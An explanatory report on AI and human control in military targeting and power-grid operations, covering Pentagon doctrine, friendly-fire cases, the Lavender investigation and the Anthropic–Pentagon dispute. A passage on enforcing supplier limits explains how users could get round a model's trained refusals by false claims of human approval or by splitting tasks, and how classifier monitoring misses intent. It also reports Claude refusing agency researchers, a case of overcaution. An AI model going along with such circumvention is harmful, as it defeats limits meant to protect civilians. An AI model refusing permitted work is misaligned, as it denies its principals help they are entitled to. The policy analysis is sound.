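The Pentagon had already approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, humans would move from in the loop to on the loop. According to the doctrine, the speed of war and rivals' progress may also require "completely autonomous systems".

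A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts could be true, because the official described current practice and the chapter describes what may come later. The official's assurance is stronger than the directive, which permits weapons that select their own targets, so the Pentagon could change its practice without first changing the directive.

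The doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It says that decisions made with AI need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use, even if they have no time to check thousands of recommendations.

For an October audit, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about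 the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled 3 of its 10 authorised positions.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also guidance in a memo, so departing from them does not violate Directive 3000.09. Still, operators would rely on continuous monitoring to learn that a weapon had started to misidentify targets, and an autonomous weapon cannot pass its second review without a plan for that monitoring.

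Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to speed up the approval of weapons against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memo does not change the rules on operational use. Drones attack in large numbers and leave little time to respond, which makes faster approval sensible but also makes people likely to rely on automatic modes.

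Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved measures on AI and autonomous weapons during the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

### When the people were wrong and the computer was right

Rules that keep a person in the loop rely on that person to catch mistakes. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, an advanced system that combines radar tracking with weapons control, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire.

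The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. They radioed warnings and received no answer. As it came closer, some crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Rogers decided to fire a little under four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

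The Navy's investigators later found from Aegis's recorded data that the aircraft had been climbing the whole time and that the system had displayed this correctly. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread what they saw.

An automatic mode would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Aegis could measure height and speed but could not tell by itself that the aircraft was civilian, so the outcome would have depended on the limits someone had set. The case shows that accidents can happen even when a human makes the decision and has ten times as long as the ship's crew in the earlier example. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to compare the reports with the display.

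### When people accepted the computer's mistake

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery, which defends an area against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had misclassified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed it was heading for them.

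The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working, and the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the jet's path changed. The crew formally made the decision, but they had little basis for rejecting the computer's classification. This is automation bias, although it would be unfair to blame the crew alone, since the Army had trained operators to trust the system.

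On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes the events in his book *Army of None*. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", apparently to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

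The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained why such mistakes were likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, with some 60 Patriot batteries on the ground, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. They engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software misread just one in a million of the friendly sightings, a few million would still produce several false targets. The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how common real attacks are, as it did with the five missiles reported to Stanislav Petrov.

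The *Vincennes* crew overrode correct data, while the first Patriot crew accepted incorrect data. A rule to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have helped in one case and made the other worse. Both crews needed a separate source of evidence, such as contact with air traffic control or a working identification signal, and enough time to use it.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

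In Gaza, the time limit came from the army's procedures. In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described an AI system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. The main check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles. The officers said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

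If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants in the army's sense. An officer approved each target, so a human was in the loop for identification, but checking the target's sex could catch only one kind of mistake. It would remove the women among those 3,700 but leave nearly all of the men.

The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants, and that the military did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

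The two accounts conflict on the most important point, how independent the examination was. The officers were anonymous and may have seen only part of the process. The military described what analysts are supposed to do, but an officer could still spend only 20 seconds on an examination that the rules require to be independent. Records of how long reviews took and how often officers rejected a target would settle much of the question.

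The ship's crew also had almost exactly 20 seconds, but here no missile was on its way. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take almost 6,200 hours, or about 39 eight-hour days for 20 officers. That is slow for an army in a hurry, but possible. A government that wanted people to make the identifications could set a minimum review time or require a second source of evidence, neither of which would be feasible on the ship.

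Directive 3000.09 would probably not cover an American system like Lavender, because the software is not obviously a weapon and an officer selects each target it proposes. The Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous weapons sets no standard for how carefully an operator must select targets.

### Current practice in Iran and Ukraine

American forces used AI for targeting at a similar scale in the 2026 war with Iran. The Washington Post reported that the military used Anthropic's software on about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Fakti, retelling the Post's report, says the software helped detect and destroy the targets, while Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian news report, says only that the military used it to identify them. Anthropic's own limits on military use are the subject of a separate dispute.

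The figure does not show how much human judgement was involved. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes. Nobody can tell which is closer to what happened without knowing how many reviewers there were and how many of the targets planners had studied before the war.

During the same war, a strike hit an elementary school next to an Iranian naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. The Bloomberg report does not attribute the strike to AI, but it says several targeting experts hope more automation would prevent such errors, for example by comparing each target with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Having AI check target lists that people have made seems one of its more promising uses in targeting, since an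 unnecessary warning takes a reviewer only a few minutes to dismiss.

In Ukraine, according to Glavcom, both sides increasingly rely on autonomous systems to hit targets. One common reason is jamming, which can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. The operator chooses a target through the drone's camera, and software keeps the drone on course if the link is lost. Under the American definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person identified the target. But once the link is lost, the operator can't call off the attack, even if a civilian walks up to the target ten seconds before impact.

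Jamming therefore makes any rule that requires continuous human control harder to follow. A state can respond by allowing only the final approach to be automatic, so a person still identifies the target. It can also let the drone search for targets by itself, which is more useful when the link fails early. The second option gives up much more human control, yet the two may differ only by a software update on the same drone.

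### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted them to conclude a legally binding instrument by the end of 2026.

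At talks in Geneva in early September, diplomats worked on a draft text. Fakti and Glavcom both retell a Washington Post report, based on three people familiar with the negotiations, that the American and Russian delegations removed several provisions during about 15 hours of closed meetings. One would have required a person to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. Others would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably, and users to take ethical considerations into account. Each delegation brought about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

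The provision on checking targets would have required human involvement in identifying only some targets. Similar wording could have exempted the ship with 21 seconds and still covered the building. The speed of modern war alone does not easily explain the provision's removal.

Removing "reliable" is stranger, because the Pentagon already requires its own weapons to be reliable. Washington may accept such standards as policy, which it can waive or revise, but not as obligations that other governments could accuse it of violating. The United States took much the same position when it voted against the UN resolution on nuclear command systems.

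In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. That month, Russia also opposed the term "meaningful human control" in a comment. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, says that neither Russia nor the United States supports legally binding rules and that both have a disproportionate influence on the talks.

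Most governments want to go further. In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. It had the support of 163 states, about five in six UN members (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The vote does not oblige any state to negotiate, and it cannot change the consensus rule in Geneva.

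The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November. Anews, a Turkish outlet, reports that the convention's members gave a group of government experts until 2028 to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Two days before the conference ended, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to the American account, agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI.

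Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She has a point, since members had previously only discussed the subject and have now agreed to produce a text. But they postponed the question that divided them, and the same governments can block a binding protocol in 2028.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The second ban would require a person to identify every human target. It would still allow a ship to shoot down missiles automatically, so it avoids the strongest practical objection to requiring a human in the loop. The ban is harder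 to apply to a vehicle with soldiers inside, because a drone that attacks the vehicle also kills them.

Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the Red Cross, argues that global treaties affect how states fight, as they did with chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines. When talks under the convention produced only limited rules on mines in 1996, supporters of a ban negotiated a separate treaty and signed it the next year. Countries that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could do the same after 2028. A separate treaty could be stronger, but the United States and Russia never joined the mine ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too.

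## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

A company that supplies AI to an army can try to reserve decisions for people by writing that limit into its contract, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did with the Pentagon. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop the limit, and excluded Claude from military contracts when the company refused.

### What Anthropic's terms ruled out

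American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

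In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put language similar to "all lawful uses" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

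### The two positions

Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave different reasons for the two exclusions. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to help the Pentagon make these systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

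He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. This seems narrower than a demand for a human in the loop, since it might still allow a weapon with a human on the loop.

The Pentagon held that the government decides what the military does within the limits of the law. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the Pentagon should do now than about whether a supplier could rule out that use of AI.

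The Pentagon's best practical argument is that commanders have to know whether a tool will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions, which nobody could do during a missile attack. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, Thayer (2026) similarly objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

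Unreliability alone justifies a warning more easily than a prohibition. A manufacturer can warn an army that a helicopter is unsafe in icy weather, but a commander might still fly it to rescue wounded soldiers. Anthropic needed a further reason to forbid the use of its AI in autonomous weapons, and Amodei gave one when he said the company would not knowingly provide a product that endangered troops and civilians. Ordinarily, a supplier can refuse business on such grounds and the customer can find another supplier. The dispute reached the courts because the Pentagon did more than that.

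### The designation and the two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

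In a memo supporting the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then cited the risk that the company would tamper with a later version.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

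| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is malicious intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
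| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The courts disagreed in large part because the laws differed, but they also read the Pentagon's motive differently on the same facts. Lin relied on the language of Trump's and Hegseth's posts and on the timing of the punishment, which came a day after Amodei's public statement. The appeals court concluded that Anthropic's public advocacy had nothing to do with the exclusion, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

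The appeals court also held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations even if the company does nothing to the model after delivery. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Lin described what appear to be the same events more mildly, saying that the refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix them. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

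Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas said at the hearing in May that there was still a concern "that the model is still unpredictable". That concern supports the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse an order in battle. It also supports Amodei's claim that such a model should not choose targets by itself, because it may attack unexpectedly as well as refuse.

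On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion remains in force for military contractors, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains.

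Michael defended the exclusion on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two Lin describes. Michael may have meant older terms that Anthropic had offered to drop, or he may interpret the ban on autonomous warfare more broadly than the company does.

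Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not force the Pentagon to accept the company's limit on autonomous weapons. Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces three "red lines", one of which prohibits using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". This prohibition sounds at least as strict as Anthropic's exclusion.

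The contract is weaker. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a passage that allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", nor may it take over other "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same authorities.

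The restriction therefore depends on what other rules require. The main one, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human in the loop. If senior officials approved a drone that hunts for radars without further human input, and no other rule required human control of it, the restriction would not stop OpenAI's model from directing the drone. Anthropic's terms would forbid that use if it were lethal. The word "independently" could also weaken the restriction, because someone could argue that a model is not acting independently if an officer switched it on.

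The clause still gives OpenAI grounds to object if the Pentagon breaks its own policy, because that would also break the contract. OpenAI cites the directive by its January 2023 date, and has claimed that the contract locks in the current rules even if the Pentagon later relaxes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that the contract does not appear to do this. Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in June. If Howard and Versweyveld are right, the Pentagon can loosen OpenAI's limit by rewriting its own policy.

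OpenAI's technical arrangements may reserve more decisions for humans than the clause does. The company provides its models only through the cloud, keeps its own safety systems running, and does not install models on "edge devices" such as drones. A drone that loses its radio link therefore can't use an OpenAI model to choose a target. But a model in the cloud could choose 50 targets and send them to 50 drones before the link fails.

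### How a supplier could enforce a limit

A supplier that relies only on a contract must discover a breach before it can enforce the terms. Lin called Anthropic's restriction "a purely contractual limit" because the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If a military team on a classified network connected Claude to a drone's targeting software, Anthropic might learn of it only from a leak, and a court could act only after the attack. A customer that also has a more permissive supplier can do the forbidden work with that company's model without breaking the contract.

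Monitoring would help with detection. OpenAI says it can verify that the Pentagon respects its red lines, using *classifiers*, programs that flag suspicious uses. This works only if requests pass through systems that OpenAI controls. The government version of Claude has a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. A classifier can also miss the purpose of a request. "Find the vehicles in this image" might come from an analyst counting lorries or from a program about to attack them. And if monitoring becomes a nuisance, the customer can move the work to a rival that monitors less.

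A supplier can instead train the model to refuse, and that training applies wherever the model is deployed, including on a classified network that the supplier can't see. But the model has only the information its users give it, so users could falsely claim that an officer will approve each target, or divide the task into harmless-looking steps. A customer that controls a copy of the model could also try to train the refusals away. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before deployment, so they could reject one that refuses too much and buy another company's.

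The September ruling makes it riskier for suppliers to build refusals into their models. The appeals court accepted that a model's training could make the model a security risk even if the company had no malicious intent. A refusal meant to prevent unlawful or careless attacks could therefore give the Pentagon a reason to exclude the supplier. Disclosing the refusal in advance would address the concern about hidden limits, but not the Pentagon's objection to having such a limit at all.

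The supplier's remaining option is to withdraw the service or threaten to. This gives it leverage only if the customer needs the product. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon, the best rival model is worth 90, and the disruption of switching would take away another 5. Losing Claude would leave the Pentagon 15 worse off. It would accept a restriction that reduced Claude's value to it by 10, but it would switch if the reduction were 20. Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto, so the Pentagon probably gave heavy weight to the principle as well as to the lost uses.

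If every leading company insisted on the same restriction, the Pentagon would have to accept it or do without their models, and it would be better off accepting even a restriction that cost it 20. But each company could win the contract by being the first to give way. OpenAI's deal shows how quickly the Pentagon could find an alternative, though it does not prove that OpenAI gave way for this reason.

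Withdrawal also works slowly or not at all once the customer has the model on its own network. Anthropic could refuse to supply new versions, but it couldn't switch off the old one. The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Amodei had promised to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another supplier. This was considerate towards the troops, but it gave up most of the pressure that a sudden withdrawal could have created. If he had refused, the government might have compelled him to help. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out.

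### The response in Congress

Congress could set a limit without giving any supplier a veto. In the month Anthropic sued, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced her AI Guardrails Act, which would ban AI control of nuclear launch. The House must still agree to that ban and to the Senate's later measures on autonomous weapons.

A law requiring human approval for lethal attacks would also change what the contracts allow. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon could no longer use any supplier's model for a lethal attack without that approval. OpenAI's clause would then reserve the decision for a person, even if its wording stayed the same.

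## Power dispatch: which grid decisions humans still make

A military attack can wait for an officer's approval, but electricity demand keeps changing while people decide how to respond. Generators must match that demand from moment to moment, so grid operators have given the fastest decisions to machines and kept people mainly for those that can wait a few minutes.

| Decision | Time available | Who decides today |
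|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a faulty line | Less than a second | Protective relays |
| Cut off customers when frequency collapses | A few seconds | Relays, at levels engineers set in advance |
| Correct small gaps between supply and demand | Every few seconds | Software |
| Set each generator's output | About five minutes | Software, while a person approves or watches |
| Choose which power stations to start | About a day | Mostly owners and software; staff can order more |
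| Order customers cut off in a shortage | Minutes | People |
| Restart the grid after a blackout | Hours or days | People |

A *protective relay* measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when they cross a preset limit. It has to act at once because a short circuit can wreck expensive equipment.

*Automatic generation control* is the program that corrects small gaps between supply and demand. ESIG's *ERCOT Regulation Service*, a page from an association of grid engineers, explains that operators need it because dispatch gives each generator a target for the next five minutes, and in that time customers switch things on and off and the wind and sunshine change.

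Choosing which power stations to start is called *unit commitment*. It happens largely a day ahead because some stations take many hours to warm up. In Texas, station owners mostly make this choice through the market. The grid operator, ERCOT, checks that they have committed enough and rarely has to order a station to start, according to ESIG.

### Two seconds to replace a lost power station

North American grids run at 60 hertz, so the current completes 60 back-and-forth cycles a second. Large generators spin in step with the current. If one fails, the others make up the shortfall from the energy of their own spinning parts, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

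How fast it falls depends on the system's *inertia constant*, the number of seconds for which that stored energy could supply the system's full output. Suppose a 50-gigawatt system with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 2 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. The frequency then falls at

2 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 50) = 0.3 hertz a second

The 2 in the numerator is the lost power in gigawatts, and the 2 in the denominator comes from the formula for kinetic energy. At this rate, the frequency falls from 60 hertz to 59.3 in about 2.3 seconds, when relays in Texas begin to disconnect customers.

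In practice, the fall in frequency slows, and may stop well above 59.3 Hz, as other generators open their valves and batteries discharge. Those responses are also automatic. A person with 2.3 seconds would barely have time to read the alarm, while the ship's crew facing an anti-ship missile had about 16 seconds to decide.

The time is likely to get shorter. Solar panels, most wind turbines and batteries connect to the grid through electronics, so they add no inertia unless engineers program them to imitate it. With an inertia constant of 2 seconds, the same loss would bring the frequency to 59.3 hertz in about 1.2 seconds.

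Large customers can cause the opposite problem by disconnecting suddenly. If 1.5 gigawatts of data centres in the example switched to their own backup power, the frequency would rise at about 0.23 hertz a second. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, has seen large customers' demand drop or oscillate within seconds. These changes leave operators little or no room to respond, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026).

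People can still keep authority over the relay settings. Engineers decide months ahead at what frequency the relays will act, how many customers each stage will disconnect, and which lines to spare, such as those to hospitals. A commander does something similar when telling a drone where, when and at what it may fire. In both cases, the machine makes the immediate decision within limits that people had time to consider.

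### Five-minute dispatch in Texas and at PJM

Economic dispatch is slow enough for a person to approve, and two of the largest American grid operators have handled it differently. At both, a program takes the generators' prices, the expected demand and the limits of the power lines, and calculates the cheapest safe output for each generator. ERCOT's *Real Time Market Operations* (2025), a set of training slides, lists what the program produces every five minutes: an output target for each generator, awards for keeping capacity in reserve, and prices.

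According to ERCOT's manual for control-room staff (2026), the dispatch program starts automatically every five minutes, and sooner if the frequency falls below 59.91 hertz or rises above 60.09. It usually finds a solution within 20 seconds. The operator checks that it has found one, that the result is reasonable and that there are no error messages. If the automatic start fails, the operator runs the program by hand about every five minutes until someone fixes the problem. The operator may also run it early, for example when the system has used about half of the capacity that corrects small gaps between supply and demand.

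The manual lists no step at which the operator approves each solution, so the human is on the loop.

PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, told federal regulators that its dispatch program ran automatically but that approving a solution "requires manual action by the PJM dispatcher" (PJM 2020). Rebecca Carroll, who directed PJM's dispatch, said manual approval let dispatchers adapt to rapidly changing conditions and helped PJM comply with several of NERC's mandatory standards.

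A dispatcher may have just heard by telephone that a power station is about to shut down, which won't appear in the program's input until the readings change. The dispatcher can leave the program's solution unapproved, correct the input and run the program again.

But approving a solution every five minutes means 288 decisions a day, or 144 in a 12-hour shift. Nobody can study the output of hundreds of generators that often, so most approvals must be quick checks for something odd. In practice, approving may differ little from watching the screen in Texas.

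Withholding approval also carries risk. If no solution had been approved for an interval, PJM proposed to base its prices on the last approved one, and generators would presumably keep following old instructions as well. If demand were rising by 100 megawatts a minute on a hot afternoon, supply would be a gigawatt short after ten minutes without a new solution, unless reserves covered the gap. A dispatcher who does nothing is therefore choosing an outdated plan, unlike a human in the loop who can stop a missile launch by doing nothing.

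PJM was already looking for ways to reduce this discretion. When the program ran more often than every five minutes, dispatchers could approve several solutions in one interval, and only about 76 per cent of the solutions set prices. Generators could therefore follow one set of instructions and receive prices based on another. After PJM began running the program every five minutes in June 2020, the share rose to 90 per cent.

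The filing listed automatic approval as a possible long-term reform that needed more study. PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2021) describes new sections on how and when dispatch runs, so the 2020 procedure may no longer be current.

### What a certified operator may order

Federal regulators certified NERC under the Federal Power Act to set mandatory reliability standards. One requires grid operators to staff the real-time desks in these control rooms with people who have passed a NERC examination and kept their certificate valid. Another requires those organisations to act to keep the grid reliable, either directly or by issuing *operating instructions* to others. A power station or utility that receives one must comply unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal.

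NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. Software may send a generator its routine five-minute target, but an emergency order comes from a person. ERCOT's manual requires staff to give such orders in three steps: the operator gives the instruction, the recipient repeats it correctly, and the operator confirms it. The procedure is meant to prevent misunderstandings, but it also makes clear who gave the order.

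These standards require a qualified person to be present but don't specify how much that person must decide. A grid operator can comply whether its staff approve each dispatch solution or only watch, and the same would be true if an AI system produced the solutions.

The hardest order an operator gives is to cut off customers. Ben Kroposki of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, an American energy laboratory, describes one such case in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts, compared with a typical winter peak of 57, and the cold disabled many power stations. Shortly before 2 am on 15 February, the frequency fell almost to 59.3 hertz, and it stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below 59.4, more power stations could have disconnected to protect their equipment, and the whole grid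 might have collapsed. ERCOT's operators ordered utilities to cut off more and more customers until the frequency recovered.

A program could have given the same orders, perhaps a minute or two sooner, so the best reason to reserve this decision for humans is accountability. More than 200 people died in the storm, many of them from the cold, and the public could reasonably demand to know who had decided to cut the power and why. Which customers lose power matters as much as how much power is cut. ERCOT told each utility how much demand to cut, and the utilities chose the neighbourhoods. They spared lines that served hospitals and other critical sites, which left some utilities with too few other lines to rotate the outages, and many homes went without power for days. People had largely decided which customers would lose power long before the storm, when they drew up the lists of protected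 lines.

Restarting a grid after a blackout leaves operators more time for judgement. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators begin with a few that do not, such as hydroelectric dams. They then connect one line and a small amount of demand at a time, keeping supply and demand in balance. A mistake can black out the part they have already restored. The work takes hours or days and depends on telephone calls and field crews, so requiring a person to approve each step would add little delay.

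### FirstEnergy's silent alarms in 2003

The authority to cut off customers doesn't help if grid operators can't tell when they need to use it. At about 2:14 pm on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and the operators did not realise this for more than an hour. During that time, power lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected one after another without setting off an alarm.

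The operators had other sources of information. A neighbouring utility called at about 2:30 to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's staff had seen no alarm and did not pursue it. More calls followed. For much of the afternoon, the regional organisation that was supposed to watch over FirstEnergy could not use its program for estimating the condition of the grid.

American and Canadian investigators later concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this but did not, and just before 4:06 pm another major line failed. Within about eight minutes, relays had disconnected lines and power stations across eight states and Ontario, and some 50 million people had lost power.

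The officers who caught the false nuclear alarm of 1979 saw a screen full of missiles, which gave them an obvious reason to check the radars. FirstEnergy's operators had a harder task because their screen seemed normal and nothing prompted them to doubt it. Requiring human approval for automated actions would not have helped, since no automated action was awaiting approval.

Helping operators handle alarms is one of the more promising uses of AI in control rooms. Kroposki notes that even regular weather can cause a lot of alarms, and *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an AI tool from the same laboratory for dealing with them. If 400 alarms arrive in ten minutes, a summary that picks out the five important ones could keep the operator from missing them. But if the tool leaves out an important one, the operator will be unaware of a problem, as FirstEnergy's operators were. Utilities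 could reduce that risk by keeping the raw alarms on a separate screen and having an independent program warn staff when the tool stops working.

### How Ukrainian crews got the power back

On 23 December 2015, attackers used passwords stolen months earlier to take over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut off roughly 225,000 customers, while some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not stop it. The attackers also wiped computers, disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

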